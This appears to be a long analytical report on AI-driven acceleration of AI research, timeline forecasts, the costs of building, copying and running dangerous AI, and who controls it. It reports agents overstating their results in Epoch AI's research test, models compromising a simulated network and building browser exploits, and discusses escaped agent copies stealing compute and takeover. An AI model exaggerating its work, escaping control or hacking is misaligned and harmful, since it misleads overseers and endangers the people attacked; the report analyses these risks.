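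The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised the best objection to the 80% figure in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, in a comment posted after METR's report. The comment noted that progress in OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when the company began training them to reason with reinforcement learning. Coding agents were then too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in this way until late 2025, so it may simply have got the same one-off benefit from this training a year later.

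This fits the figure of 1.4 for all developers, and METR's view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that unreleased models continue the faster trend, which rules out a single lucky release. But a better training method would also produce a lasting change of pace. The public evidence supports the two explanations about equally, and METR's preference for AI as the cause depends on material that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

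### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra calculates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Cotra starts with the two factors in effective compute, which are training compute and algorithmic progress. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so faster algorithmic progress must account for the whole increase. If each factor used to contribute one doubling a year, the total was two. Reaching four a year while training compute still contributes one would require three from algorithmic progress, triple its earlier rate. If algorithmic progress already supplied two-thirds of the growth, it would need to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times because the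 size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so extra labour alone brings diminishing returns. Cotra uses a standard economic model, the Cobb–Douglas function, and assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

If compute stays on its old path, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Finally, she assumes that ideas get harder to find. Several months of faster progress have used up the easier ones, so keeping up the pace takes more labour than reaching it did. She estimates that roughly ten times the labour is needed, and stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

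Ten times the labour here means every researcher works as if they had ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. This is worth more than having ten times as many staff, because the extra people would have to be managed and would get in each other's way. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls this "serial labor acceleration". In April 2026, when Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold productivity gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold acceleration very unlikely.

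Other evidence on labour is consistent with a large gain but doesn't establish a tenfold one. In informal polls that October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model sped them up about twelvefold, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He found that standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. People also overrate their tools. In METR's May 2026 survey of AI users, respondents reported a median gain of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates.

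Cotra's result is very sensitive to its starting point, because the calculation squares the rise in algorithmic progress derived from it. If AI gets 80% of the credit for METR's low figure of 1.3, the AI-driven speed-up is 1.24. If methods and training compute contribute equally, algorithmic progress has then risen by a factor of 1.48 and labour by a factor of about 2.2, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. With METR's high figure of three, the factor for labour is almost eighteen. METR's stated uncertainty therefore covers everything from AI being a useful assistant to AI having transformed the laboratory.

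### Whether the loop would feed itself

A tenfold gain in labour could still be a one-time benefit. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner, even if the stock of chips stays the same. Economists summarise this condition with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles research effort per month. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, that factor is 1 and the doublings come at a steady pace. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. When *r* is 2, for example, the factor is about 0.7, so if the first doubling takes six months, the second takes just over four and the third takes three.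 If *r* is below 1, progress slows. When *r* is one half, the factor is 2, so the doublings take six months, a year, then two years.

Nobody knows *r* well enough to say which side of 1 it falls on. Researchers have to infer it from past progress in fields such as computer vision, where they can only guess at total effort, and it should fall as the easy ideas run out. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in their 2025 paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

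A limited supply of chips makes the condition harder to meet. In Cotra's model, doubling the labour without adding chips for experiments multiplies research output by only 1.4, so *r* would have to exceed 2. This assumption, which is also why her estimate of today's labour is so high, makes an explosion less likely. However, better software can make each AI researcher more skilful as well as letting it run on less compute. If doubling efficiency brought four times as much useful labour, the threshold would go back to 1.

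Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines the same loop in stages. In the first, more capable AI supplies more research labour. He thinks the evidence is strongest for this stage, where a moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large rise in labour. In the second, labour turns into research output. The doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that progress can never outrun the growth of computing power, but a shortage of chips could still start to limit progress at five or ten times today's pace. Some new methods may also work only in larger models than anyone has trained. He only slightly raises his estimate for the last stage, which is how much progress a given amount of research brings.

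Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but that an explosion afterwards "could go either way". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against an early shortage of chips, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding. Davidson says full automation would make progress two or three times faster even if the feedback loop then faded, and he doubts that society could cope with that.

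### What happens when agents run the research

Agents have done much worse when given a whole research problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether models with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

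Kirgis and colleagues had found much the same in July, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results.

These findings are compatible with METR's. A researcher with good ideas can work many times faster with tireless assistants, even if the assistants have no good ideas of their own. Anthropic could have doubled its pace this way, and METR's finding that agents make no major contributions alone suggests that it did. The experiments are evidence about the next step, in which the company would no longer need the researcher.

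These results are weak evidence about when that step will come. Two research questions and one training method make a very small sample, the models were public ones, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models by November. Fifteen per cent of a good researcher's gain is also much more than agents could have managed two years earlier. The overstated write-ups are more worrying, because an agent that exaggerates its results makes extra work for the people who check them, and if nobody checks, other agents will build on mistakes.

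### Why the forecasts are decades apart

The AI Futures Project made its November forecast within days of METR's report. Lifland and colleagues multiplied METR's acceleration by the 80% share and got an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. They then extended several trends to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. If research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, that happens between July and September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure, and a later date when those futures must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

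The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since nearly all depend on data from one company and some depend on METR's central estimate. In August, the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. An observation that unlikely could mean that either the model or the observation is wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's low figure is 1.3 overall, and crediting AI with 80% of that speed-up would put it inside Greenblatt's range. The group was right to move its dates, but it treats 1.7 as more certain than METR does.

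It also forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Its members give such AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. By contrast, Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

Surveys of AI researchers have given much later dates. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. They also answered before the reasoning models of 2024 and the agents that followed. A year earlier, the same survey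 had put the date for tasks at 2060.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Company prefers AI researchers alone to the best human team | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Byrnes, 2025 | New brain-like method reaches superintelligence | 5 to 25 years |
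| Grace and colleagues, late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Median 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, late 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | Median 2116 |

Forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones. A superhuman AI researcher needs to write code, run experiments and choose good ones, while a machine that can do every occupation also has to lay bricks and care for patients. Someone could consistently expect the first in 2027 and the second in 2060. To expect both within a few years of each other, they would have to think the feedback loop will sustain itself, so that superhuman AI researchers quickly solve robotics and everything else. Disagreement about *r* therefore widens the range of dates much more for later milestones than for early ones.

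Forecasters also disagree because they count different things as evidence. Lifland and colleagues extend recent trends, which works well until something the trends don't measure slows progress. Research taste is a strong candidate, given the results in Epoch AI's test and METR's evaluation-design task. Survey respondents seem to rely on a general sense of how hard the remaining problems are, and in 2023 they were slow to recognise how fast AI was progressing. The trends deserve more weight over the next two years but much less for 2035, because by then any constant growth rate will have produced absurd numbers or broken down.

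The relevant date in the table depends on the danger, since none of the dates is for dangerous AI as such. The AI Futures Project fears that humans could lose control of AI at about the time companies hand their research over to it, so the first row matters most for that danger. A model that helps someone make a pathogen could come earlier, because it would not need research taste. The later rows are more relevant to danger from AI that runs much of the economy.

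### What 2027 could show

Anthropic's rate of progress will be the most informative measurement. If AI is driving the acceleration and the gains compound, the company's scores should climb at three or four times the old rate by late 2027. If nostalgebraist is right, they should keep rising at about twice the old rate, as OpenAI's did after its own break in 2024. The predicted scores are nearly the same for the first few months but clearly different by the end of the year. Other developers' results would also help, because the combined figure of 1.4 should rise towards Anthropic's if AI-driven research spreads.

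Repeating Epoch AI's test with a method invented after the models' training data ends would show whether their research taste had improved. If agents recovered most of the human gain and reported it accurately, the result would support forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher within months. Scores still near 15% at the end of 2027 would count heavily against the AI Futures Project's forecast, as would a steadily widening gap between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's internal ones.

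If a shortage of chips rather than good ideas were holding back AI progress, staff would report ever larger productivity gains and agents would propose better experiments, but the models would improve no faster. Outsiders could recognise this only if companies published their labour, computing and progress figures together, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on these matters. Unless Anthropic and its rivals release more, they will know well before any government whether AI is speeding up its own development.

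## What dangerous AI costs to build, copy and run

The cost of dangerous AI depends on whether a company is developing a capability first, matching it later or running the finished system. Developing a capability before anyone else costs billions of dollars, and the sum rises every year. Matching it a few years later costs a small and shrinking fraction of that. Running the finished system on a single job can cost less than $200.

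### Reaching a capability first

The most quoted figure is the cost of the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, charts the most expensive runs in Epoch AI's database. The record is now hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times GPT-4's cost in 2023. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the hardware and energy cost of such runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth at 3.5 times a year. A tenfold rise since 2023 is only about twofold a year, which is slower than either estimate. Companies disclose little about their newest runs, and the database may be missing the most expensive ones.

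Final-run figures also leave out most of what a developer spends. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model had cost $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that the total excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also excluded salaries. The figure is roughly what a second team would pay for computing if it already knew exactly what to do, though many readers took it as the price at which anyone could now build a leading model.

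A developer that has to work out how to build a model spends much more than the cost of the final training run. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of Anthropic's projections, that research and training compute made up $4.1 billion of the company's $9.7 billion in costs for 2025. The $4.1 billion includes experiments and abandoned runs as well as final ones. Even a $400 million final run would be less than a tenth of it.

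Spending has risen steeply since then. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's compute spending is tripling every year, and Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

The firms that build the data centres spend even more. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) put the big cloud companies' capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion this year, and by May Epoch AI put worldwide AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. Most of the resulting compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. Still, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and costs $38 billion up front. Few organisations can pay that, so the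 cost also affects who holds power.

### Matching it later

After one company has reached a capability, the price of reaching it again falls for two reasons. Better chips give more computing per dollar, and better methods need less computing. If *C*(0) is the cost today and *g* is the factor by which it falls each year, the cost after *t* years is

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

If *g* were 3, for example, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 billion divided by 81, or about $12 million, after four years.

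A better estimate of *g* multiplies the yearly gain from chips by the yearly gain from methods. Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 49% a year, according to Epoch AI. For methods, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) is still the standard estimate. It found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Multiplying that by 1.49 for chips gives a *g* of about 4.2, with a range of 2.7 to 7.9.

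| Yearly fall in cost (*g*) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 (slow methods) | $370 million | $137 million | $19 million |
| 4.2 (central estimate) | $237 million | $56 million | $3.2 million |
| 7.9 (fast methods) | $127 million | $16 million | $260,000 |

*Cost of matching a capability that costs $1 billion to reach today.*

The uncertainty in the annual rate compounds, so after four years the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of seventy. At the central rate, the cost of World A's $20 billion system would fall to $20 million in a little under five years, half the time it took in the earlier example. A government that relied on controlling a few expensive training runs would have between three and seven years before the cost fell that far.

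Even that range is probably too narrow. Ho and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well they predicted text, which is only loosely related to skill at biology or hacking. Methods may also have improved faster since. If Cotra is right that algorithmic progress at Anthropic is now two to three times as fast as it was, the yearly factor inside the company is between 8 and 23. Outsiders gain from this only when they learn the methods, through publications, former employees, theft or their own research. Secrecy therefore slows the fall in price for everyone else, which is one reason Christiano wants developers to protect their algorithms.

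The contribution from chips is also uneven. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over new orders. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of renting computing power, which had historically fallen by around 30% a year, rose 30% in four months in early 2026. During a shortage, a latecomer can rely only on better methods to lower its costs.

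Many latecomers don't need to train a model, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the hardware to run it can download it. In October 2026, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well on cyber tests as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The formula therefore gives the cost of training a model independently, which a criminal has no reason to do. If anyone finds Byrnes's cheap algorithm, the formula would be irrelevant for the first developer too.

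### Running it

Inference is billed by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. A chatbot reads a question and writes an answer once, while an agent plans, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats the cycle, often dozens of times, rereading much of its earlier work. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that agentic coding used 1,000 times more tokens than chat and ordinary code reasoning, according to Quartz (2026).

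However, a given amount of computing power can now run more agents than before. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over the year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents.

Todd estimated in spring 2026 that an H100, the Nvidia chip the industry uses as a standard for comparison, rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten GPT-5-level workers. Each would therefore cost about 20 cents an hour, although "worker" overstates the ability of a model that could not do most jobs.

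Difficult work with a leading model costs far more. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The model worked for 60 hours, and its usage cost about $100,000, or nearly $1,700 an hour, excluding the researcher's time. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it.

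The UK AI Security Institute has measured the cost of a more directly dangerous skill, hacking into computer networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes tests of the two OpenAI models on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which its staff had hardened and left without any deliberate way in. Both models compromised the network unaided in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

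Breaking into a real company would probably cost more than $168, because staff might notice the intruder. If they stopped 99 attempts out of 100, and each failure cost as much as a success, the computing bill for one successful break-in would average $16,800, which a small criminal group could still afford. Defenders who learn from each failed attempt would raise the cost further, but the test did not measure by how much.

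### Whether an autonomous system could pay its way

Some people find it reassuring that an AI system acting without an owner would need chips, which somebody would have to pay for. An agent that failed too often to cover its costs would have to shut down. Covering those costs is harder on long projects, because the agent pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones.

METR's success curve, with its steepness *b* set to 1, gives a rough estimate of what an agent would cost. An agent with a time horizon of 40 hours would succeed one time in five on a project that takes a person 160 hours, so it would need five attempts on average. Suppose its computing costs $20 for each hour of human work it attempts, which is far above Todd's figure to allow for an expensive model. Five attempts would then cost $16,000. A person paid $150 an hour would cost $24,000, so the agent looks cheaper.

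But somebody has to check which attempt succeeded. If a reviewer on the same pay spends 32 hours on each one, checking adds $24,000 and brings the agent's total to $40,000, well above the human's. Even if computing were free, the agent would cost as much as the human. The result also depends on how reliability declines with task length. If the chance of success instead halved with every further 40 hours, the agent would need sixteen attempts, and computing alone would cost $51,200.

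These costs are a good reason to expect slow automation of long office projects that are hard to check, but they offer little protection against the dangers people fear most. An intruder can tell whether a break-in has worked without paying a reviewer. An agent could steal the computing power it needs, and a state or criminal group could pay for it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the dangerous agents work inside the company that built them, and the company pays to run them.

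Cost might limit the number of escaped copies more than it prevents them from existing at all. At Todd's rate, 10,000 agents would need 1,000 H100s and about $17.5 million a year. Each agent would have to earn only 20 cents an hour, but renting that much hardware without attracting attention would be difficult. The takeover Christiano describes involves billions of copies, but Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run only 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. That memory could run billions of agents if they used efficient open models, so Christiano's copies would have to be smaller systems or spread more slowly.

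### A forecast that cost would be the obstacle

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) makes the most detailed argument that running costs would hold AI back. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and listed ten steps needed for it to arrive by 2043. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, then multiplied the estimates to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by that date.

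They gave the lowest probability, 16%, to the step in which inference falls below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker. They based their estimate of the computing an AGI needs on the human brain, which they thought performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. They were 80% sure that an AGI's needs would be within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's. They estimated that current hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and expected it to improve by no more than a factor of 100 or so within fifteen years.

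The estimate for the brain now looks like a poor guide to how much computing an AGI needs. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so if it can run ten GPT-5-level workers, each uses about 10¹⁴. That is at least a million times less than the estimate for the brain, and outside the range to which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80% probability. GPT-5 was not an AGI by their definition, so the step has not strictly been passed. But a worker that costs 20 cents an hour could use 125 times as much computing before it cost $25 an hour. If chips improved another tenfold by 2043, it could use 1,250 times as much.

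A complete AGI might need more than that, especially if it has to think at length about everything it does. The HAWK work cost $1,700 an hour, which shows how quickly the bill can grow, though few people could have done it at any wage. The step now looks more likely than not, and 16% looks much too low.

Even if this step were certain, the overall probability would rise only from 0.4% to 2.5%. Most of the remaining doubt comes from steps such as faster learning (40%), mass production of chips and power (46%) and cheap, capable robots (60%). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that any framework multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", though they thought they had avoided the usual errors.

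Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% forecast covers only AI deployed in bulk, because they took the essay contest they had entered to be asking about that. They left out systems that need to perform a catastrophic task only once, which they noted can be expensive, narrow and rare. Someone could therefore accept the 0.4% and still worry about a $100,000 discovery or a $168 intrusion.

### Whether revenue can pay for the growth

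Building the most advanced AI gets more expensive each year, so the frontier moves only as long as someone keeps paying. So far, customers have paid a surprising amount. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Their revenue had already tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025.

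Anthropic's latest accounts are more mixed. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion, up 47% on the previous quarter, compared with growth of 144% the quarter before. Another year at 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue, enough to keep up with the growth in Anthropic's compute spending. But an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. According to the company's share filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the loss came mainly from $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Anthropic seems to be short of chips because demand is high, which is less worrying than a lack of customers.

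Anthropic has responded by signing long-term commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Rubio-Licht (2026) notes in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that about $448 billion of this falls due before the end of 2030. That averages roughly $105 billion a year, while revenue is now running at $68 billion a year. Revenue would need to grow by only about half to cover the average payment, and by more to cover the company's other costs as well. The risk is that the payments are fixed for years, while much of the revenue comes from customers who pay by use and can leave.

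Lenders have been willing to fund AI spending that exceeds developers' revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom, which profits from the sale of those chips, would cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the unprotected part, which also ranks lower for repayment.

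Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth, which seems right for the next year or two. But guarantees like Broadcom's tie suppliers' finances to those of their customers. If AI revenue fell short of expectations, Broadcom would have to pay out on its guarantees just as orders for its chips were falling. The cloud companies also have less financial room than before, since Epoch AI projected in June that their capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

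The growth can't continue over a longer period unless the economy changes. You and Bye calculate that revenue tripling every year would match today's world economy in about six years, though they don't offer this as a forecast. Capital spending meets a similar limit. The computing power of newly sold AI chips multiplies by 2.5 each year and performance per dollar by 1.49, so spending on chips has to rise by about 68% a year. At that rate, $1 trillion becomes about $8 trillion after four years. Only an AI that already did a large part of the world's work could earn that much, so expecting the trend to last into the 2030s means assuming that something close to full automation arrives first.

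### What a stall would do to the dates

Training compute now grows about fivefold a year, and better methods multiply its effect by about 2.8 a year, so effective compute grows about fourteenfold. If investors lost confidence and spending on training stopped growing, better chips would still increase training compute by 50% a year, and effective compute would grow about fourfold. A capability that needs 200 times today's effective compute would then take a little under four years to reach instead of two.

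Progress in methods would also slow, because researchers need chips for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model like Cotra's but gives labour slightly more weight than compute (exponents of 0.55 and 0.45). In that model, quadrupling research compute nearly doubles the rate of software progress. A company that could not buy the chips would have to triple its research labour for the same effect.

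Tadepalli argues that Anthropic must have expanded its experiments to keep its faster researchers busy, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute for experiments is a separate input. If Tadepalli is right, a stall in compute growth would slow research more than METR's estimate suggests.

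*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that, from January 2027, companies limit research on new capabilities to 15% of their compute, down from 64% in its example. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent a takeover. On the AI Futures Project's view, therefore, even a severe shortage of research compute would cause only a limited delay.

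A financial stall would also take effect slowly. Companies would finish many of the data centres under construction, and the chips already installed would keep running, so forecasts for 2027 would barely change. A stall would most affect the dates given by people like Erdil, who expects the slower route to full automation to depend on ever more hardware. A stall in 2028 could delay that route by years.

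A crash in AI spending would delay the most capable systems, but it might also make existing models easier to copy. If the crash left data centres half empty, rents would fall, and so would the cost of matching those models. Slightly older systems would then spread faster, which would leave anyone mainly worried about misuse worse off overall.

### Figures that would settle the dispute

The most useful missing data is a breakdown of how each company uses its compute. It would show how much of the cost of being first goes on experiments, how far research depends on chips, and whether Tadepalli or METR is closer to the truth about Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this breakdown and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own. Larsen and Dean want every company to disclose it and an independent auditor to verify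 it. Comparing breakdowns over time requires figures in dollars and operations as well as percentages, because a fixed share of a budget that quadruples every year also quadruples.

To measure the cost of matching, someone could train a model to the same set of scores each year and publish the full cost, including failed runs. Three or four of these yearly figures would narrow the estimate of *g* far more than further analysis of old models. A billion-dollar capability would reach the million-dollar range in about three years if *g* is 7.9, but in about seven if it is 2.7.

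Chip rents would provide some of the remaining evidence. Todd expects the price of computing to approach the value of the work it can do. If AI could replace ordinary office staff, companies would bid up rents from about $2 an hour towards $50, a typical American white-collar wage. If rents instead started falling again as they used to, and revenue growth slowed, that would support the views of Erdil or of Narayanan and Kapoor. Rising rents alone would not prove those views wrong, because a shortage of memory chips could also raise rents.

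To measure danger directly, the UK AI Security Institute could run its simulated network again every few months, with live defenders and the best open-weight model available at the time. The first success by an open-weight model would show when the capability became available to anyone who could download the model, and the cost of that run would show how much the capability costs to use.

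## How many actors will control dangerous AI

The number of actors who control AI depends on whether one counts the developers able to train the best models, the people who hold the weights, the owners of the chips, or the officials who can give orders to all of them. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models and keeps their weights private, but it rents nearly all its chips, and in June 2026 the US government made it withdraw its two most advanced models. About five American companies can train the best models, but anyone can download the weights of models only a few months behind.

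### Developers and their landlords

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute the five leading American developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. It measures this compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
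| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, and the uncertainty ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have been ahead. Our only figures for the biggest training runs are also incomplete. Our World in Data lists GPT-6 Astra's as the largest, at about 9.4×10²⁶ operations, nearly fifty times GPT-4's. The top seven runs it lists are all from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic is probably missing because about half the models in the database, including many of the newest, have no compute figure.

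Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its report *Who owns the world's compute?* finds that Google alone holds about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022. Some developers also rent chips to their rivals, as SpaceX now does to Anthropic and Google.

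Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If the US government wanted to restrict frontier training, it could start with a handful of companies under its own laws. But Chinese developers have come close to the frontier with their much smaller share, so a country's share of compute is a poor guide to whether its developers can build a near-frontier model.

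### How far behind the published models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and counts back to the first day a public closed model scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

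Other measures give a longer lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from METR's time horizons, and the lag in hacking ability is six or seven months. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on a single index and found that the gap would close on 3 December. Dborin doubted the result because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka found a gap of three months on a related index.

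A lag in months can also hide a growing difference in capability. If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every *D* months, and open models are *L* months behind, then closed models can finish tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/D)

Mozilla's figures are a lag of 4.4 months (*L*) and a doubling time of 5.5 months (*D*), which give a factor of 1.74. With the same lag and METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the factor is 2.3. If an intelligence explosion cut the doubling time to one month, the factor would be 21. Open models would still be 4.4 months behind, but they would be far less useful for defending against the best closed models.

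Raschka compares only public models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, a model from another developer that matches it three months after release is five months behind Anthropic.

Published models can still do serious harm even with a lag of several months. When software developers publish a security fix, an attacker can study it to find the original flaw and exploit it before users install the update. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which Epoch AI's researchers gave this task to the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Without human help, it broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The researchers could not repeat the result with Google's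 Chrome, though they thought a stronger model or better prompting might succeed.

### Who can give orders

Officials who can order a company to withdraw a model have some control over it, even without chips or the model's weights. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that a licensing system now exists in practice.

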